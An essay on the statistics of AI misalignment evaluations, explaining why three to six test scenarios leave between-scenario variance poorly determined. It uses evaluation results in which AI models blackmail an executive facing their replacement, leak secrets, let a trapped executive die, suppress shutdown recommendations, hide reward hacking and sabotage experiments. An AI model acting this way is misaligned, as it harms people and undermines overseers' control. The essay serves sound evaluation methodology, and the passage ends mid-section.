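# Estimating between-scenario variance from three to six scenarios

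## Scenarios as a sample, and the variance between them

Between-scenario variance measures how much an AI model's behaviour changes from one test situation to another. It matters because researchers study misalignment (a model's tendency to act against the wishes of the people who deploy it) by running the model many times in fictional situations where it can behave well or badly, then counting the bad outcomes. Each situation is called a scenario, and each run is called a rollout. Rollouts can cost a few cents each, but someone has to write every scenario, so many findings rest on thousands of rollouts in only three to six scenarios. Ecologists, people who run medical trials on whole clinics, and meta-analysts (who pool the results of separate studies) have worked for decades with many measurements from very few groups, and they too want to draw conclusions about groups that nobody measured.

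Three widely used scenarios come from *Agentic Misalignment*, a 2025 Anthropic study in which the model plays an email agent at a fictional company. In one, the agent can blackmail an executive who is about to replace it. In another, it can leak a military contractor's blueprints to a rival firm. In the third and most extreme, the executive is trapped in a server room with too little oxygen, and the agent can cancel the emergency call. A 2026 replication tested other models on the same scenarios, with 100 rollouts of each. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open-weight model, blackmailed in 0% of rollouts, leaked secrets in 49% and let the executive die in 11%.

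Suppose somebody now writes a fourth scenario, in which the agent can falsify an audit. What do these three numbers say about it?

The three rates differ by more than chance variation between rollouts can explain. The usual 95% intervals run from 0 to about 4% for blackmail, from 6 to 19% for the death and from 39 to 59% for the leak, and they do not overlap. The overall rate of 20% describes none of the three scenarios. Blackmail is not the least common behavior for every model. In the same replication, Kimi K2.6 blackmailed in 71% of rollouts and let the executive die in 4%. The replicators think Qwen never blackmailed because it could not carry out such a scheme coherently, but they do not extend that explanation to the other two scenarios, which Qwen handled well enough. A forecast for the audit scenario has to start from an estimate of how much scenarios differ, and only three scenarios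 are available for making that estimate.

### The two-level model

The standard description splits each scenario's result into three parts:

d_j = mu + u_j + e_j

Here d_j is the estimate in scenario j, where j runs from 1 to J, and mu is the average over all the scenarios of interest, tested or not. The difference between scenario j's true value and mu is u_j. Its standard deviation is tau, the between-scenario standard deviation, and tau squared is the between-scenario variance, which meta-analysts call heterogeneity. The error from running scenario j only n times is e_j, and its standard deviation is s, the within-scenario error. For Qwen, J is 3 and n is 100. In practice s differs somewhat between scenarios, but using a single s keeps the formulas readable and doesn't affect the argument.

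An analyst can separate u_j from e_j only because each scenario has many rollouts. With one rollout per scenario, an unusual scenario would look the same as an unusual run. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) criticizes studies that take one output per prompt because leaving a source of variation out of an analysis adds its variance to some other factor, making that factor look more important than it is.

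Analysts usually convert rates to log-odds before fitting such a model. The log-odds of a rate p is the natural logarithm of p/(1-p), so 50% becomes 0, Qwen's 11% becomes -2.1, and 99% becomes 4.6. Rates are limited to between 0 and 1, but log-odds have no upper or lower limit, which suits a bell-shaped distribution of u_j. The within-scenario error is then roughly 1 divided by the square root of n·p·(1-p), or 0.20 for Qwen's leaks and 0.32 for the deaths. The blackmail rate is exactly zero, so its log-odds are minus infinity. One common solution is to add half a rollout to the counts with and without blackmail, which gives log-odds of -5.3 with an s of 1.4. Another is to fit a logistic model to the raw counts, which avoids taking the logarithm of zero.

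The estimate d_j can also be a scenario effect, the change that a manipulation causes within one scenario. Rates and effects have different taus, and one can be small when the other is large. For example, under a goal conflict and a threat of replacement, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 96% of Anthropic's rollouts in one scenario and leaked documents in 96% in another. When Anthropic added direct instructions not to do these things, blackmail fell to 37% and leaking to 75%, which are drops of 3.7 and 2.1 on the log-odds scale. Scenarios can also start at very different rates and all shift by the same amount under a manipulation.

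Tau also depends on the scale used to measure the effect. In the 2026 replication, a safety instruction reduced DeepSeek V4 Pro's blackmail rate from 99% to 64% and its leaking rate from 54% to 12%. The drop in percentage points was larger for leaking (42 against 35), but the drop in log-odds was larger for blackmail (4.0 against 2.2), although a rate of 99% from 100 rollouts leaves an error of about 1.0 on the blackmail figure. A claim that an effect "varies little between scenarios" is therefore incomplete unless the scale is specified.

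### What extra rollouts can shrink

If the scenarios are independent of each other, each d_j has variance tau² + s², and the average of J of them has variance

tau²/J + s²/J

Running more rollouts lowers s² roughly in proportion to 1/n but doesn't change tau², which is a property of the scenarios. The table uses illustrative values of 1.5 in log-odds for tau and 20% for the typical rate.

| Scenarios (J) | Rollouts in each (n) | Total rollouts | tau²/J | s²/J | Standard error of the average |
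|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 300 | 0.75 | 0.021 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 0.75 | 0.002 | 0.87 |
| 6 | 50 | 300 | 0.375 | 0.021 | 0.63 |

Ten times the rollouts buys almost nothing. The same 300 rollouts spread over six scenarios do much better.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derives the same split for question-and-answer tests by assuming that the questions are drawn at random from an unseen "super-population". In Miller's worked example, where question difficulty is uniform between 0 and 1, answering every question twice instead of once cuts the variance of the average score by a third. Four answers cut it by half and six by five ninths, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds. Miller's formula gives a 66% cut for 100 answers, so a study with 100 rollouts per scenario already has almost all the reduction in variance that repetition can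 give.

Miller also warns against computing one standard error from all the pooled answers, because answers to the same question are not independent. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, links this mistake to pseudoreplication, an old error in experimental biology, and quantifies it with the design effect from survey sampling, 1 + rho·(n-1), where n is the number of rollouts per scenario and rho is the correlation between two rollouts of the same scenario. In an extreme example, pooling Qwen's 300 rollouts gives an average rate of 20% with a standard error of 2.3 percentage points, while computing the standard error from the spread of the three scenario rates gives 15 points. Rho is about 0.4 and the design effect about 41, so the 300 rollouts provide about as much evidence about the average over scenarios as seven independent ones would.

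All of this concerns the average. The audit scenario has its own u_j, a new draw with standard deviation tau, which does not shrink as J grows. *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis* (Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter, 2009) emphasizes the distinction between inference about the mean of the distribution and inference about the whole distribution. A question about a new scenario requires inference about the whole distribution, even when a paper answers it with an average and an error bar.

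### Random effects, fixed effects and degrees of freedom

An analyst who treats the u_j as draws from a distribution and estimates its spread is treating scenario as a random effect. With a fixed effect, the analyst assumes no such distribution and either estimates each scenario's value separately or assumes one value common to all. Both approaches are legitimate, for different claims. Somebody who wants to know only whether Qwen leaks blueprints in Anthropic's leak scenario needs s but not tau. Treating scenarios as fixed becomes a problem when the conclusion is about models under threat in general.

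Psychologists have called this the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy" since 1973, when Herbert Clark described experimenters who tested a few dozen words and drew conclusions about language as a whole. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) applied Clark's point to a well-known result on mathematical reasoning. An earlier team had made 50 variants of each of 100 school maths questions, changing the names and numbers, and reported that accuracy dropped across 25 language models. Długosz and colleagues re-ran 20 of the models and fitted a logistic model with a random effect for each question, so that the 5,000 variants were not treated as 5,000 independent questions. Only 8 of the 20 models showed a statistically significant change in accuracy.

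Their model gives each question its own baseline difficulty but assumes that rewording has the same effect on every question, so in the notation above it has a tau for rates and none for effects. They also resampled whole questions to get their intervals, which guards against some of what the formula leaves out. The model lacks a random slope, the term that would let the effect vary between questions. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) suggests adding one when a study applies its conditions within the same items, as misalignment studies do when they run each scenario with and without a threat.

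Długosz and colleagues had 100 questions. A study with only three scenarios is limited by its degrees of freedom, the number of independent pieces of information available for estimating a variance. Estimating the average of three scenario results uses one degree of freedom, which leaves two for estimating the spread between scenarios. In general, J scenarios leave J-1, whatever n is. With fewer degrees of freedom, the spread is known less precisely, so the interval must be wider. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side with unlimited degrees of freedom, 2.57 with five, and 4.30 with two. The estimate of tau is also less reliable, and with two degrees of freedom it can easily be half the true value. *A validity-guided workflow* advises treating results from fewer than about five groups as essentially descriptive.

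### Exchangeability

Something has to justify treating three scenarios as draws from anything. Nobody keeps a list of all possible scenarios from which to pick at random, and the model does not strictly need one. It needs exchangeability, which is a judgement about symmetry: if someone shuffled the labels on the scenarios before showing the results, the analyst's expectations would be the same. *A Bayesian framework for multilevel data under model mis-specification* (2026) sets this out in two layers. Rollouts are exchangeable within a scenario, and the true scenario values phi_1, …, phi_J (each equal to mu + u_j) are exchangeable with each other, usually on the ground that nothing known beforehand tells them apart. If one can also imagine the list of scenarios going on indefinitely, a theorem of Bruno de Finetti's gives

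p(phi_1, …, phi_J) = ∫ ∏ p(phi_j | theta) dQ(theta)

The product runs over the J scenarios, and theta stands for mu and tau. Exchangeable scenarios behave as if mu and tau had been fixed first and every scenario then drawn independently from the distribution they define. The unknown Q represents the analyst's uncertainty about mu and tau. The two-level model therefore follows from ignorance about which scenario is which, even if nobody drew the scenarios at random.

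Knowing how the scenarios differ can make it unreasonable to treat them all as exchangeable. If half of them threaten the agent with replacement and half do not, few people would treat their labels as interchangeable. *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* (2024) notes that groups may differ by measured characteristics, and that the model should then express that dependence. Here, one can add a term for the threat and assume exchangeability only among scenarios of the same type.

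The untested scenario must also be exchangeable with the tested ones, which is a harder problem. Three laboratory scenarios may be exchangeable with each other and still be a poor guide to how an agent would behave in a real accounts department, if the process that produced them would never have produced that department. Anthropic developed its scenarios on two of its own models, Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Claude Opus 4, and kept updating the prompts to make harmful behaviour by those models more likely. It also removed ethical alternatives: colleagues had already tried to change the executive's mind, and the chief executive and the board were out of reach. *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, by thezvi, quotes the researcher Aengus Lynch on "iterating hundreds of prompts to trigger blackmail in Claude".

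Keeping only the drafts that produce a behaviour is a sensible way to show that the behaviour can occur, and Anthropic described the work as a stress test. But if the scenarios are treated as a sample, this selects on the outcome. For the models used in the search, mu becomes an average over the drafts that worked, so it will be too high for scenarios in general. The effect on tau is less clear. Discarding drafts with low rates should make the remaining rates more similar, and Claude Opus 4 did score high on all three scenarios (96%, 96% and 65%). For a model that played no part in the search, rates could vary more across the same scenarios, as they did for Qwen.

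Anthropic found that prompts tuned on Claude also produced blackmail in most other companies' models. This surprised its researchers, and thezvi gives it a lot of weight. The finding is good evidence about new models in an old scenario, but not about the audit scenario.

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) describe a scenario in which a coding agent objects to an experiment and can sabotage it. They found the scenario by searching, mostly against Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Gemini interfered in 19 of 20 rollouts. The error bar on that rate runs from about 76% to 99%. They say it covers how far the rate might move in another 20 runs of the same scenario, which is s. They also caution that a low rate for another model may only mean that nobody looked for the version of the scenario in which that model would interfere.

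A more deliberate approach is to decide first what the scenarios should represent. In *AM-Bench*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) criticise the original three scenarios as few, synthetic and contrived, and lay out a grid of five threats, such as shutdown or loss of data access, by seven industries, with one scenario in each of the 35 cells. The grid defines the population the sample is meant to represent, and the five threats can enter an analysis as fixed effects because they are the taxonomy's complete list. The scenarios are still not a random sample. Each one also needs a kind of misdeed for the agent to commit, and crossing the grid with all seven kinds would give 245 cells, some of them implausible. Zhang and colleagues wrote the threats and opportunities by hand, and they warn that five scenarios per industry may not reflect real workplaces. But they revised each scenario until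 it seemed realistic and varied enough, a criterion that does not depend on how often a model misbehaved in it.

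## Why three to six scenarios barely determine the variance

The obvious way to estimate how much scenarios differ is to take the standard deviation S of the scenario results d_j, with J-1 as the divisor. Qwen's three rates are about -5.3, 0 and -2.1 in log-odds, which gives an S of 2.7. But S describes only the three scenarios that were written, and tau is the standard deviation across all the scenarios that could have been written. With so few scenarios, S can be far from tau, and the two-level model lets us calculate exactly how far.

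### From the model to an interval

Both u_j and e_j are independent and bell-shaped, so each d_j is a draw from a normal distribution with mean mu and variance tau² + s². Cahoon and Martin (2019), in *Generalized inferential models for meta-analyses based on few studies*, start from the same model, except that they let s differ between studies. If the analyst knew mu, each (d_j - mu) divided by the square root of tau² + s² would be a standard normal variable, and the sum of J squared standard normals has, by definition, a chi-square distribution with J degrees of freedom. In practice the analyst has to use the average of the d_j in place of mu, which costs one degree of freedom:

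(J-1)·S² / (tau² + s²) follows a chi-square distribution with J-1 degrees of freedom

If tau is zero, the left side becomes (J-1)·S²/s², which is Cochran's Q, the statistic meta-analysts usually use to test whether studies differ at all. Once s is small compared with tau, more rollouts barely change the distribution.

A chi-square variable with two degrees of freedom averages 2, but 95% of its values fall between 0.051 and 7.38. So with three scenarios and a negligible s, 2S²/tau² falls in that range in 95% of studies. Solving for tau gives a range of √(2/7.38) = 0.52 to √(2/0.051) = 6.3 times S. The table repeats the calculation for other values of J, with 20 scenarios for comparison.

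| Scenarios (J) | Degrees of freedom | Lower end for tau | Upper end for tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0.52 S | 6.3 S |
| 4 | 3 | 0.57 S | 3.7 S |
| 5 | 4 | 0.60 S | 2.9 S |
| 6 | 5 | 0.62 S | 2.5 S |
| 20 | 19 | 0.76 S | 1.5 S |

The lower end hardly changes as the number of scenarios rises from three to six, while the upper end falls by more than half. A few scenarios with clearly different results are enough to show that tau isn't small, but they provide very weak evidence that it isn't large.

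For Qwen, three hundred rollouts give an interval for tau of roughly 1 to 17, after a rough allowance for the large error on its blackmail rate. If tau were 1, about two thirds of scenarios would have odds within a factor of three of the typical odds. If it were 17, about four in five scenarios would produce the bad behaviour less than 1% or more than 99% of the time.

When s is not negligible, the same steps give an interval for tau² + s², and the analyst subtracts s² from both ends. If the lower end becomes negative, the interval for tau starts at zero.

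All this assumes that the u_j follow a normal distribution. If extreme scenarios are more common than a normal distribution implies, S² is even less stable. The variance of S² is the square of the true variance multiplied by (2/(J-1) + k/J), where k is the excess kurtosis, which measures how heavy the tails are. It is zero for a normal distribution, and six scenarios are too few to estimate it.

### Imprecision and skew

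The typical relative error of S² as an estimate of the variance is √(2/(J-1)), which is 100% for three scenarios and 63% for six. This imprecision is the largest of the problems, and no estimator can remove it because the data lack the information.

The errors are also lopsided. With three scenarios, the distribution of S² is highest near zero and falls steadily. S² is below the true variance in 63% of studies, and its median is only 69% of the true value. A few very large estimates offset the low ones, with S² more than three times the true variance in 5% of studies. S is less than half the true standard deviation in 22% of studies with three scenarios and in 6% of studies with six.

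In a standard example from industrial chemistry, six batches of an intermediate product each went into five preparations of a dye. The batches correspond to scenarios in a small misalignment study, and the preparations to rollouts. *A Simple, Linear, Mixed-effects Model*, a 2011 draft chapter on the lme4 software for mixed models, estimates the between-batch standard deviation at 42.0 grams of dye, with a 95% interval from 12.2 to 84.1. The 99% interval has no lower limit. The chapter describes intervals for a variance as "estimate minus a little, plus a lot", and lme4 does not print standard errors for variances because a symmetric error bar would misrepresent their uncertainty.

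The interval also depends on the method. If the within-batch error is treated as known, the chi-square result gives an interval of 20 to 114 grams for the same batches. JuliaStats' *Parametric bootstrap for mixed-effects models* simulates 10,000 data sets from a fitted model and refits the model to each one. The shortest range containing 95% of the resulting estimates is 0 to 54.7 grams, and the estimates spike at exactly zero.

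The last range is so much lower because it shows where new estimates would fall, and estimates tend to be too low. It comes from a simulation that assumes the true value is 37.3 grams (the maximum likelihood estimate, discussed below). The chi-square interval instead contains the values of tau that could plausibly have produced the observed batches. The chapter's interval of 12 to 84 is meant to do the same, but it uses an approximation that works best with many groups. With six scenarios, the choice of method can therefore double the upper limit on tau.

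### Bias, and what REML repairs

Maximum likelihood (ML) estimates are the parameter values that make the data most probable. ML estimates of variances tend to be too low because the d_j lie closer to their own average than to the true mu, and ML doesn't correct for this. In the simple model, ML divides the sum of squares by J, whereas S² divides it by J-1. Restricted maximum likelihood (REML), the default in lme4, does make the correction.

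REML and ML give different estimates for the dye data. The variance of the six batch averages, S², is 2,254, and variation between preparations accounts for 490 of it (s²). REML subtracts 490 from 2,254 to get 1,764, which is a standard deviation of 42.0 grams. ML first multiplies 2,254 by 5/6, so it gets 1,388, or 37.3 grams. With three scenarios, ML's factor would be 2/3.

lme4 offers REML only for models with normally distributed errors. An analyst who fits a logistic model to raw counts is usually back with a form of ML and its low estimates.

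Even with REML, taking the square root of the estimated variance gives a standard deviation that is too low on average. Suppose the true variance is 1 and two studies estimate it as 0 and 2. The estimates average 1, which is correct, but their square roots are 0 and 1.41, which average 0.71 rather than 1. The table shows the size of both biases when s is negligible.

| Scenarios (J) | Average variance, ML | Average variance, REML | Average standard deviation, ML | Average standard deviation, REML |
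|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67% of true value | 100% | 72% | 89% |
| 4 | 75% | 100% | 80% | 92% |
| 5 | 80% | 100% | 84% | 94% |
| 6 | 83% | 100% | 87% | 95% |

In *Mixed model simulations*, the ecologist Ben Bolker simulated 500 data sets with three groups and 500 with five. Each group had five observations, and the true standard deviation was 1 both between and within groups. When he fitted the data sets with REML, the estimated between-group standard deviation averaged only 0.81 with three groups and 0.86 with five. The estimate was exactly zero in 18.2% of the three-group data sets and 4.8% of the five-group ones. Bolker guessed that other mixed-model software would behave the same way.

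In 2024 Kalman Toth asked a mailing list for mixed-model users whether REML itself was at fault, in a thread called *negatively biased variance estimates of random factors with few levels*. Toth had repeated the simulation with much less variation within groups, so that hardly any estimates would be zero. The estimated standard deviation was still too low, by 11% with 3 groups, 7% with 5, 4% with 10 and 1% with 20. A classical analysis of variance, which should be unbiased, gave the same results as REML.

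John Fox, a statistician at McMaster University, suggested that the variance estimates were unbiased and only their square roots were biased. Fox reran Toth's code with 5,000 data sets per setting and saved the variances. Their averages were within 2% of the true value for every number of groups, which convinced Toth. Toth's percentages are also close to those that taking the square root would produce by itself (11%, 6%, 3% and 1%). The estimates in Bolker's simulation fell further short because more of them were zero, and because averages over 500 runs have an error of two or three percentage points.

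S is a biased estimate of the standard deviation, although S² is an unbiased estimate of the variance. The bias is small compared with the variation between studies. With three scenarios, S is 11% too low on average, but its standard deviation across studies is 46% of the true value. Dividing S by 0.89 would correct the average but leave a single study about as uninformative as before.

REML's good results for the variance also depend on study size. *Simulation study of estimating between-study variance and overall effect in meta-analysis* (2019) compared five estimators on standardized mean differences, a common measure of treatment effects. REML was nearly unbiased when studies had at least 100 participants, but its estimates were too low in smaller studies. The widely used DerSimonian-Laird estimator, which is based on Cochran's Q, still gave estimates well below the true variance with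 250 participants per study. The two methods give identical estimates if every study has the same known s, so they differ only when s varies between studies or has to be estimated.

### Estimates of exactly zero

An analyst estimates tau² by subtracting s² from S². If the difference is negative, software reports zero, because a variance can't be negative. This happens whenever the scenarios differ less than rollout error alone would make them differ on average, which is quite likely when tau and s are of similar size. The chi-square result gives the probabilities.

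| True tau | Zero estimates, 3 scenarios | Zero estimates, 6 scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63% | 58% |
| half of s | 55% | 45% |
| equal to s | 39% | 22% |
| twice s | 18% | 4% |

A between-scenario variance estimate of zero is weak evidence that scenarios don't differ. With three scenarios, an estimate of zero is only 1.6 times as likely when tau is zero as when tau equals s.

Replacing negative variance estimates with zero also biases the variance estimate upward. With three scenarios and tau equal to s, it is 21% too high on average, because negative values no longer balance the high ones. The standard deviation estimate is still 24% too low on average. Fox said in the mailing-list thread that anyone checking an estimator for bias should not censor or drop the zero and negative estimates.

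Extra rollouts shrink s, which can make zero estimates much rarer but does little about the other faults. For rates, the problem is often small already. At a rate of 20%, 100 rollouts give an s of 0.25 in log-odds, and if tau is 1.5, only about 3% of three-scenario studies would produce a zero. Zeros are more likely for scenario effects, because 100 rollouts in each condition give an s of about 0.35, and effects may well vary less between scenarios than rates do. If their tau is also 0.35, a three-scenario study has a 39% chance of producing a zero, which would imply that the manipulation works equally well in every scenario. Four times the rollouts would halve s and cut that chance to 18%.

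In *Utilizing subgroup information in random-effects meta-analysis of few studies*, Huang, Röver and Friede (2025) re-examined six trials of SGLT2 inhibitors, a class of diabetes drugs, for their effect on the risk of dangerously high blood potassium. The hazard ratios, which compare the risk on the drug with the risk on placebo, ranged from 0.67 to 0.90. The original meta-analysis estimated tau as zero and concluded that the drugs cut the risk by 16%, with a 95% interval of 0.76 to 0.93 for the hazard ratio. Huang and colleagues warn that with so few trials, an estimate of zero may not be unusual even if the true effects differ substantially.

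Their own estimator adds information from patient subgroups within each trial and is designed to err towards overestimating tau. It gave about 0.10 on the log scale and moved the upper end of the interval for the effect to between 0.97 and 0.98, close to no effect. Another estimator, which uses a prior to rule out zero, gave 0.07. A version of the chi-square interval for tau that allows for different errors across trials runs from zero to about 0.23. The average effect is 0.17 in size, so the same trials that gave an estimate of zero variation are also compatible with variation larger than the average effect.

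The lme4 chapter makes the same point with an artificial data set laid out like the dye experiment. The six batch averages in the artificial data visibly differ, yet both ML and REML estimate the between-batch variance as exactly zero. According to the chapter, this estimate means only that the differences are too small to justify including random effects in the model. Dropping the random effects then assumes that all the batches are the same, which the data don't establish.

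### Six scenarios for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Few misalignment studies have more precise data within each scenario than *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study of what makes models act without authorization. Its 11 test environments are built on six underlying scenarios. The table shows results for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in one environment from each scenario.

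| Scenario | What counted as unsanctioned | Count | Rate | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic misalignment | Misconduct by an email agent, adapted from Anthropic's scenarios | 4,668 of 5,081 | 92% | 2.43 |
| Hiding reward hacking | Recommending deployment although copies of the model had gamed their tests | 639 of 1,014 | 63% | 0.53 |
| Power preservation | Suppressing a message that recommends discontinuing the AI | 267 of 1,086 | 25% | -1.12 |
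| GPU procurement | Failing to send an email the user had asked for | 382 of 1,775 | 22% | -1.29 |
| Email spam filter | Marking an AI-related security alert as spam | 249 of 1,745 | 14% | -1.79 |
| Self-exfiltration monitoring | Failing to escalate an incident in which an AI copied itself out | 230 of 2,935 | 8% | -2.46 |

Every scenario has more than 1,000 rollouts, so s is between 0.05 and 0.07, which is negligible here. S is 1.79, so the 95% interval for tau runs from 1.1 to 4.4, even with 13,636 rollouts in total. The average log-odds correspond to a rate of 35%. About two thirds of scenarios would have rates between 15% and 62% if tau is 1.1, and between less than 1% and 98% if tau is 4.4.

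A team that ran only three of these six scenarios would have had 20 possible sets. Power preservation, GPU procurement and the spam filter give an S of 0.35, and the team might have reported that Gemini behaves much the same across scenarios. Agentic misalignment, the spam filter and self-exfiltration monitoring give 2.65. S depends mostly on whether the set includes agentic misalignment. All ten sets that include it have an S of at least 1.77, and the other ten have an S of at most 1.57. Agentic misalignment contributes 58% of the squared deviations among the six scenarios, and without it the S of the remaining five would be 1.11.

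The chi-square intervals for tau are wide enough to show this uncertainty. The interval runs from 0.18 to 2.2 for the set with the smallest S (0.35) and from 1.4 to 17 for the set with the largest (2.65). Both include 1.79, the value from all six scenarios. Reporting S without its interval can mislead, because 0.35 and 2.65 look like contradictory findings about the same model.

Several of the 11 environments are variants of the same scenario, and their results are similar. The three versions of power preservation gave rates of 25%, 21% and 20%, and the three versions of agentic misalignment gave 92%, 89% and 77%. Using all 11 environments would give an S of 1.69, and treating them as independent would narrow the interval to between 1.2 and 3.0. That interval would be too narrow, because the result for one variant is little help in predicting the result for a completely different scenario.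 S also depends on which variants are chosen. Taking one environment per scenario in every possible way gives values from 1.24 to 1.81.

The interval for tau also depends on which scenarios are in the sample. Järviniemi and colleagues consider the spam filter, GPU procurement and hidden reward hacking scenarios ambiguous as evidence of misbehaviour. A model that doesn't send the email may be asking the user for confirmation, and many models recommended deployment without having read all the transcripts. An analyst could reasonably leave these three out. The remaining three have an S of 2.53, and the interval becomes 1.3 to 16.

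## Which conclusions depend on the variance and which do not

With six scenarios, Gemini 2.5 Pro's tau could be anywhere from 1.1 to 4.4. How much this uncertainty matters depends on the claim. "Gemini misbehaves about a third of the time" could describe the six scenarios the researchers ran, the average over all scenarios of that kind, or the next scenario somebody writes. A paper can also make a claim about tau itself, such as that behaviour hardly depends on the scenario.

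| Claim | Standard error | 95% interval for Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| The typical rate in these six scenarios | √(s²/J) | 34% to 36% |
| The average over the population of scenarios | √((tau² + s²)/J) | 8% to 78% |
| The rate in a new scenario | √(tau² + (tau² + s²)/J) | 0.4% to 98.7% |
| How much scenarios differ | (a claim about tau itself) | tau from 1.1 to 4.4 |

The standard error for a claim about the tested scenarios includes only rollout error, because their u_j are part of what the analyst wants to know. The standard errors for the population average and for a new scenario also include tau. The one for a new scenario includes it twice, because that scenario has its own u_j. The calculations use log-odds, so the "average" is the rate of a scenario with average log-odds. The intervals that depend on tau extend 2.57 standard errors to each side, the multiplier for five degrees of freedom.

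Pooling all 13,636 rollouts gives an interval of 46.4% to 48.0%, which matches none of these claims. Agentic misalignment has the highest rate of the six scenarios and supplied 37% of the rollouts, so it pulls the pooled rate up. Counting each scenario equally gives 36.4% to 38.0% (slightly above the table's figure, because this averages rates rather than log-odds). Both intervals come from the same rollouts and are less than two points wide, but they are more than eight points apart. Järviniemi and colleagues reweighted their data before combining environments so that sample counts would not dominate the results.

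Papers often report an average without specifying whether it only describes the scenarios tested or also predicts behaviour in new ones. Zhang and colleagues report that Gemini 3.1 Pro misbehaved in 62.1% of rollouts on average across their 35 scenarios, and in 84.6% under its worst condition. Using the average to describe those 35 scenarios doesn't require tau, but forecasting the model's behaviour in a different office does.

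### A simulation in which the variance did no harm

Some conclusions hold even when tau is poorly estimated. Gomes (2022), in *Should I use fixed effects or random effects*, simulated tree heights at 3, 5 or 10 forest sites, with 30, 60 or 120 measurements in total, and generated 10,000 data sets for each of the nine combinations. Average height varied between sites with a true variance of 1, and the variance within sites was also 1. Trees grew taller with more sunlight (a slope of 2) and, much more weakly, with more carnivores (a slope of 0.2). Gomes fitted every data set twice, once with site as a random effect, using REML in lme4, and once with a separate fixed intercept for each site.

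Both methods estimated both slopes without noticeable bias, and the 95% intervals contained the true slope in about 95% of data sets. Coverage for the random-effects version was somewhat below 95% with only 30 measurements, but the number of sites made little difference.

The estimates of the between-site variance were much worse. They were too low on average, especially with few sites and few measurements. (REML underestimates standard deviations but not variances, and both have a true value of 1 here, so Gomes may have averaged standard deviations.) Estimates at or near zero, which software reports as a "singular fit", were common with few sites. With 10 sites and 120 measurements, only one fit in 10,000 was singular. Except in the smallest data sets, singular fits made the slope estimates almost no worse.

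The slopes came out well because Gomes gave every site the same slope. Measurement i at site j follows

y_ij = mu + u_j + beta·x_ij + e_ij

where x_ij is the amount of sunlight and beta is its slope. Subtracting each site's own averages from both sides gives

y_ij - ȳ_j = beta·(x_ij - x̄_j) + (e_ij - ē_j)

The site effect u_j has dropped out, and so has tau. Only measurement error remains. It depends on the number of measurements, which did matter more than the number of sites in Gomes's results.

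The u_j cancel only if the predictor varies within each group. Suppose a misalignment study includes a threat of replacement in three scenarios and leaves it out of three others. Then each u_j stays in the comparison. If tau is 1.79, as estimated for Gemini, the difference between the two sets has a standard error of 1.46 in log-odds, however many rollouts there are. The threat would have to multiply the odds of bad behaviour about 58-fold to reach statistical significance. A reviewer quoted in the *Review History* of Gomes's paper says that with designs like this, the analyst might do better to average the measurements at each site, since repeating them adds so little.

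### When the effect itself varies

Gomes left varying slopes to future work. Oberpriller, de Souza Leite and Pichler (2022) simulated them in *Fixed or random?*, using the effect of temperature on the height of plants on two to eight mountains, with about 200 plants on each. For each case they generated 5,000 data sets in which the average effect of temperature was zero, and counted how often it tested as significant. With a sound test, this should happen 5% of the time.

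When temperature had the same effect on every mountain, almost every model produced 5% false positives, even one that ignored the mountains. This agrees with Gomes. The model that ignored the mountains lost power, the ability to detect a real effect, when mountains had very different average heights.

When the effect differed from mountain to mountain, the choice of model mattered a lot. Ignoring the mountains produced false positives in about 20% of data sets when the variance of the slopes was 0.01, and in about 80% when it was 0.25. A mixed model with a random slope had a false positive rate of 1% with two mountains and 3% with eight, among fits with no zero variances. Among singular fits, the rate was around 10%, because a model that estimates no variation between mountains treats all the plants as if they came from one mountain.

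Misalignment studies usually run each scenario with and without the manipulation, so the scenario's baseline cancels, as each site's baseline did in Gomes. The effect in scenario j is beta + v_j, where beta is the average effect and v_j is that scenario's departure from it. Because v_j doesn't cancel, varying the manipulation within each scenario resembles Gomes's case only if every v_j is zero.

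An analyst who gives each scenario its own baseline but assumes one common effect will report a variance of s²/J for the average effect. As an estimate of the average over all scenarios, its true variance is (tau² + s²)/J, where tau is now the standard deviation of the v_j. In the earlier example, where tau and s are both 0.35 with 100 rollouts per condition, a manipulation with no average effect would look significant in 16% of studies. With 1,000 rollouts per condition, that rises to 55%. Adding scenarios doesn't lower these rates, because the reported and true variances are both divided by J. Adding rollouts raises them, because it makes the estimate more precise for the few scenarios tested, and the analyst mistakes this for precision about scenarios in general.

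Järviniemi and colleagues use a model of this kind to combine environments. Their logistic regression has a separate baseline for each pair of model and environment, and it holds the effect of each of 12 factors, such as threats or conflicting goals, constant across environments. They say in a footnote that it would be more principled to let a model's sensitivity to a factor vary by environment, so that even a very large sample from one environment would count as a single data point. They add that this would take many more environments than they could build.

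Their results also suggest that effects vary. They fitted a separate regression for each of the 253 pairs of model and environment and checked the direction of the significant effects. Goal instructions and goal conflicts increased unsanctioned behaviour, as expected, in 92% of cases. Threats had less consistent effects, and human oversight had the least consistent. Even effects with a consistent direction can vary in size. For the Claude 4.5 models, goal conflict had an especially large effect in the GPU procurement environment, where those models almost never misbehaved without it. The error bars on the combined effects are therefore reasonable for the environments tested but too narrow for environments in general.

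With a single scenario, an analyst can't estimate tau. The post *testing gemini models for scheming tendencies* describes Gemini models summarizing a budget spreadsheet that recommends replacing them. Removing a sentence about wiping the model's weights cut sabotage from 6.2% to 0.2%, a 33-fold reduction in the odds. This is useful evidence about why the models misbehave in the spreadsheet scenario, but whether a similar sentence would matter as much in another scenario depends on how much its effect varies between scenarios.

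### Predicting a new scenario

Analysts express a forecast for a new scenario as a prediction interval:

m ± t·√(tau² + SE²)

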